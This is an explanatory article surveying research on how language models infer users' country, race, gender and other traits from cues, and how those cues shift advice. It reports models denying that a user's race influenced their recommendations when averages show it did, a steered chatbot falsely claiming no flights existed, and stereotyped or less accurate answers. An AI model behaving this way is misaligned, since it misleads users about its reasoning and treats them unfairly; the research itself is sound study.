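Language models do not apply Bayes' rule explicitly, so how well they infer a background has to be tested by experiment. Miao and colleagues built CAPRI, a dataset of 4,992 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation is about one of 172 images, such as a picture of a thermometer or a room, and ends with a question about that image. A language model wrote the conversations as templates with two blanks, then filled the blanks with items for each country, such as a personal name, a postcode, a newspaper or a mains voltage. The Brazilian and Japanese versions of a conversation therefore differ only in those details.

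The researchers varied how much the conversation revealed about the user's country. In the least revealing versions, the model saw only the final question, or a whole conversation with neutral phrases such as "an online platform" in the blanks. Other versions contained one or two cues, and in the most explicit version the user stated which of the ten countries they were from, for example "I am from Brazil". In one task, the models named the user's country. In a separate task, they answered the question about the image, and the researchers checked whether the unit, such as degrees Celsius or reais, suited the user.

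On the 3,672 conversations about units and prices, the models' accuracy at naming the country rose from near zero without cues to about 80 per cent after one cue, and was almost perfect after two. Accuracy on units started at 30 to 60 per cent, since a model can guess a plausible unit from the picture. It rose much more slowly and fell well behind accuracy on countries, although the models were instructed to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. One model, Llama 3.2, did badly on units even when the user stated the country outright.

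Miao and colleagues describe what a model should do with a formula that extends Bayes' rule:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | conversation, background) × P

The model should work out the right answer for each possible background, then weight those answers by how likely each background is. The models evidently could infer a background and knew which answer suited it, but they failed to combine the two. When prompted to infer the background before answering, the best model in each family chose the right unit at least as often as it named the right country. A wrong guess about the country can still give the right unit, since a model that mistakes a Brazilian for an Argentine will still use Celsius.

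Model size also mattered. With these instructions, the largest Gemma model explicitly used the inferred background to choose its answer in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for the smallest. Developers can therefore make a model use cultural cues. But a model may infer the user's country without adapting its answer, so unadapted answers don't prove that a system hasn't profiled the user.

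Without any cues, the models most often answered, correctly, that the user's country was unknown. The largest Qwen model, an exception, named the United States 94 per cent of the time. The same models preferred metric units, which Americans seldom use, but one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave every price in dollars. Their defaults do not describe one consistent user.

The dataset also has questions without a correct answer, such as whether a clock shows afternoon or evening. Answers differed more between countries as cues accumulated. But in Gemini's answers about clocks, a single cue changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. The model had reacted to a cultural cue without giving an answer specific to any culture. For questions like Ana's, where nobody can look up the right answer, a change in wording after a cue is therefore weak evidence of cultural adaptation.

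To check the cues, Miao and colleagues asked people who had lived in each country for at least five years to answer in the chatbot's place. These participants chose the right unit or currency in 91 per cent of cases overall but only 77 per cent for Brazil, the lowest of the ten countries. The researchers suggest that Brazilian cues are easy to confuse with Spanish or Portuguese ones. Gemini may have confused them too, since Brazil was the country for which implied cues changed its answers to the open questions most and a plain statement of the country changed them least.

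### Conversations with real users

Neplenbroek and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, real people's conversations from PRISM and asked it to pick each user's age, gender and five other attributes from short lists. The users mostly hadn't described themselves. The researchers chose PRISM because its participants could decide what to talk about, which should make them easier to identify than people who were given an opening line. Kimi refused some conversations, generally on controversial topics, and answered for 7,481 of the 8,011.

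A fair test compares a model with the majority baseline, the score from always guessing the most common group. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, which equals the percentage of correct guesses when a model picks one option each time.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
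| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |

Kimi beat the baseline only on gender and English proficiency. On education it did no better than picking at random. It tended to label people as male, young and native speakers of English. It scored 68.4 for ethnicity, almost five points less than a program would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

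A model might contain information that does not appear in its answers, so Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained probes on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. A probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict the user's attributes from the numbers inside a model as it reads a text. The probes usually beat the baselines in some of the models' later layers, but not by much. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 when the probe chose among all the groups, and around 70 when it chose between two groups of equal size. English proficiency was again the easiest to predict, probably because it shows in the writing itself.

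The same study measured whether users from different groups get different advice. The team added 50 questions on each of five areas (salaries, government benefits, medicine, law and politics) to the end of each conversation, one at a time, and three models answered them. Where the recommended salary differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other areas, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about two and a half questions in 50. But recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, and answers in the other areas by up to 50 percentage points.

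That contrast exaggerates the point, because averages always vary less than individuals. It is fairer to compare pairs of users. With the Gemma model, two people from the same group who discussed the same topic received salary recommendations that differed by $1,494 on average. The difference rose by $14, to $1,508, if they came from different groups, and by $184, to $1,678, if they came from the same group but discussed different topics.

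Topics were generally the best predictors of the advice. In the Community Alignment data, a statistical model using topics and other features explained 78 per cent of the variation in Llama's recommended salaries. People who had chatted about luxury travel were told to ask for more, and those who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search were told to ask for less. Some links had no obvious explanation. Talking about pets, for instance, made the models more likely to recommend a doctor.

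Demographic groups discuss different topics, so a model can respond to them differently without inferring who anyone is. For example, younger PRISM users talked more about job searches, which were associated with lower salary recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore call topics partial proxies for demographic groups. When they added topics to their statistical models, the influence of demographic attributes typically fell by about 14 per cent, so most of that small influence remained. Telling the language models to ignore user characteristics helped only with political questions. An earlier chat about budget flights might affect the advice Ana gets about her manager more than her upbringing does, and hiding her name would not prevent this.

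### Why the results differ

CAPRI measures whether a model recognises a strong cue, while the results of the PRISM experiment also depend on how often real conversations contain one. Every CAPRI conversation with cues includes at least one detail that the researchers chose because it points to a particular country. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that real conversations very rarely mention the user's demographics. A question about how to cook rice, for example, gives a detector almost no evidence of the user's background.

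Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose 10 per cent of conversations contain a decisive cue, and the model infers the user's background correctly in 98 per cent of them. In the rest, it guesses the most common group and is right 60 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 60, or about 64 per cent, which is barely above the majority baseline of 60 because most conversations lack a decisive cue.

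The two experiments also had different base rates. CAPRI's ten countries are about equally common, so always guessing one of them would be right about a tenth of the time, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. In PRISM, always guessing the largest group was right 50 to 73 per cent of the time. A real service in Toronto would have base rates more like PRISM's.

CAPRI and PRISM also differ in what counts as a correct answer. In CAPRI, the correct country is the one whose cues the researchers planted, so a Brazilian student in Paris who bought a thermometer from a French shop would count as French. Both cues always come from the same country, so nobody in the dataset has mixed cues, such as a Japanese surname and a Toronto phone number. PRISM participants reported their own attributes, so a model could be wrong about them in ways that CAPRI does not allow.

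The comparison is limited because country was not among the seven attributes Kimi had to guess, and a conversation may reveal where people live more readily than whether they are married. Kimi also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and stronger models might infer more. The lack of reasoning is unlikely to be the main explanation for the difference in results, though, since the models in CAPRI named countries almost perfectly without it.

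### Reading the model's picture of its user

TalkTuner, a prototype that displayed a chatbot's internal picture of its user beside the chat, popularised the idea that chatbots form such pictures. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user played a given role, such as an older adult or a person with a college education. They then trained probes on the internal states of Llama 2 Chat 13B to identify the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate on conversations not used in training.

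The researchers could also change how the model represented the user by pushing its internal state towards one group or its opposite. This changed the answers in the expected direction for 93 to 100 per cent of test questions. When they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and claimed that none existed.

When 19 volunteers tried TalkTuner, it inferred their age, gender and education correctly 78 per cent of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70 per cent for men and 59 per cent for women. Nearly all the volunteers were young adults, all had degrees, and 11 were women, so always guessing "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time. By the standard Neplenbroek and colleagues applied to Kimi, TalkTuner showed no skill on average with real people.

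Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, also questions the high scores on invented conversations. Garg trained a classifier that only counted words and short phrases in the same conversations, without looking inside any model, and it scored 92 to 98 per cent. The published scores for reading a model's internal picture of the user all fell within the classifier's margin of error. The role-played users had revealed their attributes in their wording, so a probe could succeed by detecting that wording. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user. The experiments that changed the model's answers are better evidence that something inside it matters, because counting words cannot explain their results.

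Viegas (2024), one of TalkTuner's creators, had raised the same question in a talk, asking whether the probes found "a world model or a word model". When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe reads the chatbot's internal state and labels the user wealthy. The chatbot may represent the user as wealthy, or it may just associate Rolls-Royces with money. In Ana's case, a nationality probe might respond to the word "Tanaka" whether it was her own surname or her manager's.

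Later work confirms that results from planted cues carry over poorly to natural conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that opened with a statement or stereotype about the user. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. The scores on natural conversations measure agreement with the model's own answers when asked about the user, so even the better probes show only what the model assumes, which may be wrong.

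Holmov and colleagues also averaged these internal pictures across conversations. In all three models, the average corresponded to a middle-income European man with no particular politics. The probes assigned high confidence only to his lack of harmful intent. This default probably reflects the conversations in the study, but it suggests that a model may start from a particular kind of person when cues are missing.

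Probes can only look for attributes that researchers listed in advance. A newer method, published by Anthropic on Transformer Circuits Thread, trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. The descriptions have included users' gender and occupation without anyone asking for them. They could in principle reveal that a chatbot had assumed Ana was Brazilian, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be faithful.

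Chen and colleagues repeatedly saw that when TalkTuner's probe was wrong about a user, its reading still matched how the chatbot was treating that person, so it could explain the chatbot's answers. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses when he asked what to wear to a party. He had not mentioned his gender, and the display showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman.

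## How weak cues produce stereotyped and inconsistent answers

A language model calculates each word of an answer from everything in its context, including details that the user did not intend as instructions. When Ana Tanaka asks about the mistake in her manager's report, her name, her phrasing and the topics of her earlier chats all change how likely each reply is. This can happen even if the model makes no definite guess about who she is. To measure the effect, researchers keep the question fixed, change one cue and compare the answers.

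### Names

*Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis in which the user's name was the most common single entry in the chatbot's memory. The researchers took the 30 most popular first names among Facebook users in each of 30 countries and gave each name to four open-weight models in a short introduction ("My name is ..."), followed by a question about food, clothing or traditions. Another model then judged whether the first suggestion in each answer came from the culture associated with the name. Its judgements matched human labels on 91 per cent of 300 sampled answers.

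The models favoured some cultures even when nobody gave a name, so the researchers subtracted that default:

effect of a name = share of culture-specific answers with the name − share without any name

On average, names raised the share of culture-specific answers from 0.1 to 5 per cent for clothing and from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent for traditions. The effect varied widely between countries. It was strongest for names from Japan, Korea, India and the United States, at between 20 and 35 percentage points. Models mostly gave generic answers for Brazilian names, and some made fewer Canadian suggestions when given a Canadian name than when given no name.

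For names shared by several countries, the models' answers tended to lean towards one of them. For users called Maria, 11.5 per cent of answers leaned towards Mexico, 3 per cent towards Brazil and 0.8 per cent towards Portugal. Pawar and colleagues also asked the models directly where each name came from, first allowing several countries and then only one. For 55 per cent of the Brazilian names and 92.5 per cent of the Canadian ones, the models included the right country in their list but chose a different one when they had to pick, which the researchers call flattening.

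Given the base rates, the United States is a reasonable best guess for a user called James, but it is a mistake to write the answer as though that guess ruled out the other possibilities. The study used only first names, so it didn't test a combination like Ana's. If surnames work the same way, "Tanaka" would probably affect the answers she gets more than "Ana" would, and she would get suggestions suited to Japan.

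Some of these suggestions may be welcome, as Pawar and colleagues acknowledge, since a user called Takashi may well want sushi. Their measure counts cultural suggestions but doesn't record whether users want them. But people do worry about what a system infers from their names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes a survey of Muslim community members who expected their names to be among the main reasons a language model might judge them unfairly. In another survey it cites, 19 per cent of job applicants had altered their names because they were concerned about discrimination.

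### Recommendations and denials

Advice about where to live or study matters more than food suggestions, which are easy to ignore. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven chatbot models, asking for recommendations of American universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only hinted at it, through grammar typical of a dialect or a detail associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers used government statistics to find the share of people of the user's own race in each recommended place, then averaged those shares.

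Stating a user's race strongly changed the recommendations for everyone except White users. Items associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. The researchers chose the items by prompting each model for what it associated with each race, so the models were already likely to respond to them. An ordinary hobby would probably have a smaller effect.

After each set of recommendations, the researchers asked the model whether the user's race had influenced its choices. When the user had only hinted at their race, the models' answer was yes at most 7.7 per cent of the time. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users, grouped by the model's answer.

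| Model | No identity cue | Cue, influence not acknowledged | Cue, influence acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

The models acknowledged the influence in the most obvious cases. But even when they did not, they suggested neighbourhoods with more Black residents to Black users than to users who gave no cue. A denial is therefore poor evidence that a cue had no effect, although a comparison of averages can't show which individual denials were false. A model generates its explanation of an answer as new text, which may not describe how it arrived at that answer. If Ana asked whether her surname had affected the advice about her manager, a "no" should not reassure her much.

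The explanations for the recommendations also followed stereotypes. In one comparison, where students expressed the same worry about cost and differed only in dialect, the models put more emphasis on lenient admissions for Hispanic students and on part-time work for Black students. Even when users asked for their race to be considered, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8 per cent of the three cities' Black population.

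Removing every cue got rid of the stereotypes but did not make the recommendations neutral. Requests without any sign of race produced results close to those for White users, so White users had nothing to gain by saying more about themselves. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a chatbot should tell users when it has taken their identity into account and let them control whether it does.

### Interests that suggest a different user

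Stereotyped cues can also change the model's internal representation of the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) ran 14,000 templated conversations through three small open-weight models. A simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating a demographic group, and then asked six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items were neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of one group, such as miso soup for Asian users. The researchers trained probes on the introductions alone, so the probes learned from stated identity or its absence, not from stereotypes.

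When users did not state their race, the probe on Gemma 2 labelled them Asian in 7.4 per cent of conversations with only neutral items and 98.8 per cent of those with stereotypically Asian items. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent by the end of the conversation. A probe may partly be detecting that an item such as miso soup is Japanese, rather than what the model infers about the user, but the models' answers changed too. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival of "my culture", Llama described Korean street food and K-pop. Yet when the user asked directly, "What is my race?", none of the models named the stereotyped group more than 2 per cent of the time.

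Stating an identity did not always prevent this. In some conversations, users stated their group at the start and then mentioned interests stereotypical of another. For several groups, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56 to 74 per cent of these conversations and the stated one in only 24 to 39 per cent. Llama mostly followed users' stated identities, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time.

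Neplenbroek and colleagues partly fixed the problem by pushing the model's internal state towards the user's stated identity, which restored that identity in most conversations. When the user had stated nothing, they pushed towards "no information" instead, but this made answers to indirect questions, such as the request for a story, mention the stereotyped group even more often. The correction therefore needs a true statement of the user's identity, which a system relying on cues doesn't have.

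These conversations were much more one-sided than real ones, since every question after the introduction pointed to the same group. In a real conversation, Ana might mention miso soup once because she had it for lunch. The experiment shows that a run of such details can outweigh a plain statement, but not how often this happens to real users.

### Dialect, style and fluency

The answers people get from a model can depend on how they write as well as what they write about. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) cites an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who gave language models tweets supposedly written by a criminal defendant. The models were more likely to choose a harsh sentence when the tweets were in African American Vernacular English than when they were in Standard American English. Kantharuban and colleagues found almost no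 effect of dialect on recommendations, so the influence of dialect seems to depend heavily on what the model has to decide.

To study natural writing instead of translated tweets, Kearney and colleagues added questions in five areas, including medicine and salaries, to real conversations from PRISM. They wrote the questions so that the user's identity should not affect the answers. For example, a doctor checked that the decision to seek care for each symptom did not depend on the patient's demographics. Neplenbroek and colleagues later used this test in their study of conversation topics.

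Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered differently for different groups in all five areas. In some areas, their answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. Both models were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor to users from most non-White groups than to White users with the same symptoms, and less likely to recommend it to older users than to younger ones. Both also recommended lower salaries to non-White users, although the largest average gap was just over $400.

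The figure of more than half the questions includes any question with a statistically detectable difference, however small, so it is less alarming than it sounds. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability that the model would say "yes", so a change from 52 to 49 per cent could count. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence has the most effect. A small change in probability can still reverse the advice a user gets, but the figure does not measure how many users this affects.

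The design also does not isolate "the way you talk", because each conversation had a topic as well as a style, and some users may have stated who they were. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topics predicted the advice best, so part of the apparent response to a group's language is a response to the topics its members discussed.

Users who seem less fluent may also get less accurate answers. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) placed short user biographies before factual questions. Models gave fewer factual answers when the biography described someone with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. The models were given a description of the user, so the experiment does not show that a few grammatical slips would have the same effect. If they did, the harm would be worse than an unwanted restaurant tip, because the user would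 have no second answer to compare the less accurate one with.

One possible explanation is that models form something like a first impression of whoever wrote the prompt. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained probes to rate prompts on warmth and competence, the two scales psychologists use to describe stereotypes. The probes' ratings helped predict how good an answer would be and how much it would hedge. The models gave inconsistent replies when asked directly for their impressions. The link between impressions and answer quality is a correlation, and a confusing prompt might both make its writer seem less competent and be harder to answer well.

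### The language of the prompt

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) shows that writing in a country's language and naming the country have different effects on a model's answers. GPT-4o answered orange, as most Americans would, when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had the local knowledge but did not use it when the language was the only cue.

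The researchers tested seven models on questions with two possible answers, one American and one from a country where people speak Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali. They defined the gap as:

gap = P(local answer | English question + "I live in ...") − P(local answer | question in the local language)

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 points for one model in Bengali. Gemma 2 9B, the model studied most closely, chose the Turkish answer 56 per cent of the time when the question was in Turkish, barely above chance, and 91 per cent of the time when the prompt also named the country. Larger models had smaller gaps.

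A single word placed before the question, such as the name of a local dish, city or currency, brought the models' results close to those they produced when the country was stated. This is convenient for users who live in that country, but somebody in Toronto who mentions a dish because she is planning a dinner party could trigger the same change.

The researchers also asked for 24 short stories, 30 times each. Naming the country made the versions of each story more similar in every model tested (in Gemma 2 9B, similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368), and a second model judged the stories more stereotypical. Adding a "culture" direction to the model's internal state kept the stories almost as varied as before, but raised the share of Turkish answers only to about 70 per cent. Nobody from these countries judged the results, and the benchmark assigns each language to only one country.

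While Veselovsky and colleagues found language too weak as a cue, it can also be too strong. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) considers a user whose identity the system already knows. A model M is inconsistent if its answers to the same user u and question x differ in meaning between two languages:

M(u, x, l₁) ≠ M(u, x, l₂)

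A prompt in Spanish, for instance, can lead a model to draw on associations with Spain, regardless of the user's profile. The paper treats this as a failure to follow instructions, since the user's stated identity should outrank a guess based on language. Suppose Ana has told a chatbot that she works in Toronto and later asks a workplace question in Portuguese. The reply should be in Portuguese but still apply to an office in Toronto.

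The effect of language also depends on the model. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured how individualist or collectivist three models' answers were. Stating a country strongly affected all three. But when users wrote in their native language, Claude's answers became more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. At most one of those directions can be right for a given group of users. In *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), language had little effect on JEV's answers. When the prompt described nobody in particular, JEV scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, on a scale from its answers as an American (0) to its answers as a Saudi (1).

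### Cues that disagree with each other

Most of these experiments use one cue to represent a group. Researchers who test a model with Black-sounding names, for example, usually describe the result as the model's behaviour towards Black users. That is justified only if other cues for the same group would produce the same behaviour. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts.

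They asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for advice on health, salaries and law, and signalled that the user was Black or White, and male or female. They used four kinds of cue:

- a stored memory giving the user's first name
- a stored memory stating the user's race, gender or both
- an earlier conversation by a real person from the group
- for Black users, a translation of the question into AAVE

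For each question, they calculated how far the cue moved the answer:

shift = answer with the cue − answer without it

They then correlated these shifts across thousands of questions. If models respond to the group, different cues for Black users should shift the same answers in the same direction. If models respond to the kind of cue, a Black-sounding and a White-sounding name should have similar effects, because both add a name to the prompt.

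The results strongly favour the second explanation. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 under the same cue, while the shifts for the same group under different kinds of cue correlated at 0.66 on average. Names and stated identities agreed fairly well, at 0.84, but AAVE correlated with the other cues at 0.49.

A rough calculation shows how little of the shift depended on the group. Suppose each shift is the sum of a part due to the cue's form, which is the same for both groups, and an independent part due to the group. The correlation between groups is then

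V(form) / (V(form) + V(group))

where V is the variance of each part across questions. A correlation of 0.98 means that the group accounts for 2 per cent of the variation in the shifts. For stated identities, where the correlation was 0.89, it accounts for 11 per cent. The model is simplified, but it explains why comparing answers with and without a name mostly measures the effect of adding any name.

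The choice of cue could even reverse the direction of a group difference. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, by more than chance would explain. The count was the same for men and women. A test using only one cue would have given the opposite direction to most cues in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. Dialect and real conversations, the cues most like everyday use, disagreed with the majority most often.

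This is partly because some cues reveal the group more clearly than others. The researchers asked the models to identify the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often the model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue. The ranges for names cover three lists of names.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
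| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

Cues also carry other information. AAVE changed the grammar and vocabulary of the question, and earlier conversations made the prompt longer and raised its reading level. Reading level helped predict the answers in all nine combinations. The model's own guess about race did so in seven, where it had a larger effect than the race the researchers meant to signal. In salary advice, the guess changed recommendations by $339 to $1,239, depending on the model.

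OLMo 2 is the clearest example of a cue affecting answers without any detection. It never identified an AAVE speaker as Black, yet its answers differed more between AAVE and standard English than the other two models' answers did. The dialect changed the advice directly, and there was no guess about race to correct.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these findings. It tested six cues on seven models: a name or a stated identity, each placed in either the system's instructions or the user's message, and an earlier conversation written by either a person or a language model. Across 1,666 questions, the correlations between answers under different cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96.

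The difference arises largely because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the shifts that cues produced in the answers. Suppose a model recommends salaries of $60,000, $90,000 and $150,000 for three jobs. One cue raises the first by $1,000 and lowers the second by the same amount, and another cue does the reverse. The shifts then correlate at −1, but both sets of answers put the jobs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Answers to the same questions will nearly always correlate, because each answer depends mostly on the question.

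Weeber and colleagues found the same instability in whether models treat groups differently. They compared groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute (age, gender or ethnicity). Only one combination showed a significant difference when names were in the system's instructions, but 20 did when identities were stated in the user's message. Nine did with real conversations, which they consider the most natural cue. Only two of those nine showed exactly the same differences under any other cue.

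Two studies reached opposite conclusions about age. In one, the prompt stated the user's age, and models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users than for younger ones and told older users to see a doctor more often. Kearney and colleagues, who used real conversations with questions from the same benchmark, found that models recommended lower salaries to older users and were less likely to send them to a doctor. The two teams tested different models, which may explain some of the difference. A developer who relied on either study alone could still correct for age in the wrong direction.

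### What this means for a detector

A system that guesses a user's background and then adapts its answer to the guess assumes that once the background is known, the cue that revealed it makes no further difference:

P(answer | background, cue) = P(answer | background)

Experiments by Tonneau and colleagues contradict this assumption for race and gender. A detector could identify Ana as Brazilian equally well from her name, a message in Portuguese or a remark about São Paulo, but the model could still give her a different answer for each cue. Won and Hu's comparison of English personas with native-language answers suggests that the assumption also fails for culture.

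Developers who test a system with names can't assume the results hold for users it identifies by dialect. Deleting the detected label is not enough to make answers neutral, because the name or phrasing that produced the label is still in the prompt. A confident guess based on several cues doesn't guarantee a consistent answer, even if every cue points to the right country. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting the result for each instead of an average.

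The study covered only two racial groups and two genders in the United States, and it restricted answers to "yes", "no" or a number. For dialect, it compared AAVE with standard English because no equally clear White dialect was available. Nobody has run an experiment of this size on national cultures, where the cues would include languages as well as names.

### How large the group differences are

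However, the average differences between groups are often small, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found with the PRISM and Community Alignment conversations. Other studies support this for some cues. Kearney and colleagues also found small salary gaps, and Tonneau and colleagues found that names and earlier conversations usually produced nearly equal average results for Black and White users.

The reply is convincing for the situation those experiments covered, in which a user has one earlier conversation in English and then asks a question with a short, fixed answer. It does not cover dialect, the language of the prompt, or stated identities, which had much larger effects. It also does not cover the suggestions and stories where the clearest stereotypes appeared. A yes-or-no answer has no room for tone, so these experiments can't show whether a model would encourage more deference in Ana than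 in a colleague with a different name.

A small average effect can also hide large effects on individual users that cancel out. If a cue wrongly makes advice more cautious for half of a group and less cautious by the same amount for the other half, the group's average does not change, but every member gets an answer based on something irrelevant. This matters as much for personalisation as a gap between groups does, because each user sees only their own answer.

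### When a wrong guess is stored

A wrong guess may do little harm if the next conversation starts fresh, but many chatbots keep memories of their users. Kantharuban and colleagues noted that ChatGPT's memory was on by default at the time, and that users had to read through the entries to find out what it had saved about their identity.

The experiments with stereotyped interests show directly that a model's mistaken picture of the user can last within a conversation. The mistaken picture often grew stronger over six rounds of questions, and in Gemma it could displace what the user had said at the start. Simhi and colleagues (2026), cited by Neplenbroek and colleagues, found that a model that has refused a request or flattered the user is more likely to do so again in the same conversation.

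The effect over weeks is a matter of argument, but storing a guess could make it more powerful by changing its form. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, models identified a Black user as Black less than 2 per cent of the time from an earlier conversation, but two of the three models did so more than 99 per cent of the time from a stored memory stating the same thing. A system that guesses from a conversation and then saves "the user is Brazilian" turns one of the weakest cues into the strongest. Unless the entry is marked as a guess, the model cannot distinguish it from something Ana said about herself.

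The guess may then produce its own supporting evidence. If a chatbot keeps comparing Ana's office with offices in Brazil, she may reply by talking about Brazil, and the system then bases its next guess partly on those replies. She is unlikely to object to an assumption she can't see, and the system may treat her silence as agreement. Each step is plausible, and experiments support some of them separately, but none of the studies described here followed real users through the whole loop.

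Even without a loop, storing guesses concentrates the errors on fewer users. Suppose a system guesses wrong 20 per cent of the time. If it made a new, independent guess in each of 20 conversations, a typical user would get about four answers based on a wrong guess. If it guesses once and stores the result, the average is still four, but one user in five gets such answers in all 20 conversations and the rest never do. Those users are likely to be people like Ana, whose names and histories point to more than one country, and the errors will continue until somebody corrects the stored entry.

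## Collecting preferences from the user directly

A system that asks users what kind of answer they want does not have to guess where they grew up. It can ask through a settings page, a box for written instructions, an interview with the model, or a choice between two answers.

| Form | What Ana does | Effort | What the system obtains | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings or sign-up questions | Picks options such as "formal" or "brief" | A few clicks | One value for each option on the page | Her preference isn't on the page, or depends on the task |
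| Written instructions | Describes what she wants | A few sentences, and the thought behind them | Anything she can put into words | She has to foresee what will matter, and the model may misread her |
| Interview | Answers the model's questions | A few minutes | Reasons, exceptions and points she had not considered | The questions may be irrelevant or may influence her |
| Paired choices | Reads two answers and picks one, perhaps 5 to 20 times | Little thought but a lot of reading | Evidence of preferences she can't easily describe | A click does not reveal its reason |

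### Settings, written instructions and interviews

A settings page takes the user little effort, but its designers have to decide in advance which preferences matter. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested question-asking systems on tasks with 20 to 30 possible preferences each, such as humour, storytelling or formal definitions. The simulated users cared about only two to four of them on average. A page with five options would probably miss most of what a given user cares about, and a page with thirty would be tedious. The options also limit what users can ask for. If the page offers "direct" and "polite" as alternatives, a user can't choose both.

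Written instructions remove those limits. Ana could write, "Be direct, but keep the language formal when I write to my manager", which combines two traits with a condition. But she has to think of the instruction first, and the model has to interpret it correctly. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of a user who says they enjoy articles about tennis. That person might follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve.

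An interview can clear up this kind of ambiguity. Li and colleagues ran an experiment with 388 people and three tasks: recommending articles, deciding which e-mail addresses a program should accept, and judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Participants had five minutes to convey their preferences. Some wrote a paragraph, while others answered yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, answered its open-ended questions, or judged cases it invented. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

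The interviews did better than the written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons, on a measure that rewards learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three tasks, although their advantage in the bread task could be due to chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and they found yes-or-no questions and invented cases the easiest.

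The e-mail task shows that written instructions can be unreliable. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. GPT-4's predictions in this task were slightly worse with the written instructions than with no information, though Li and colleagues note that this may be noise.

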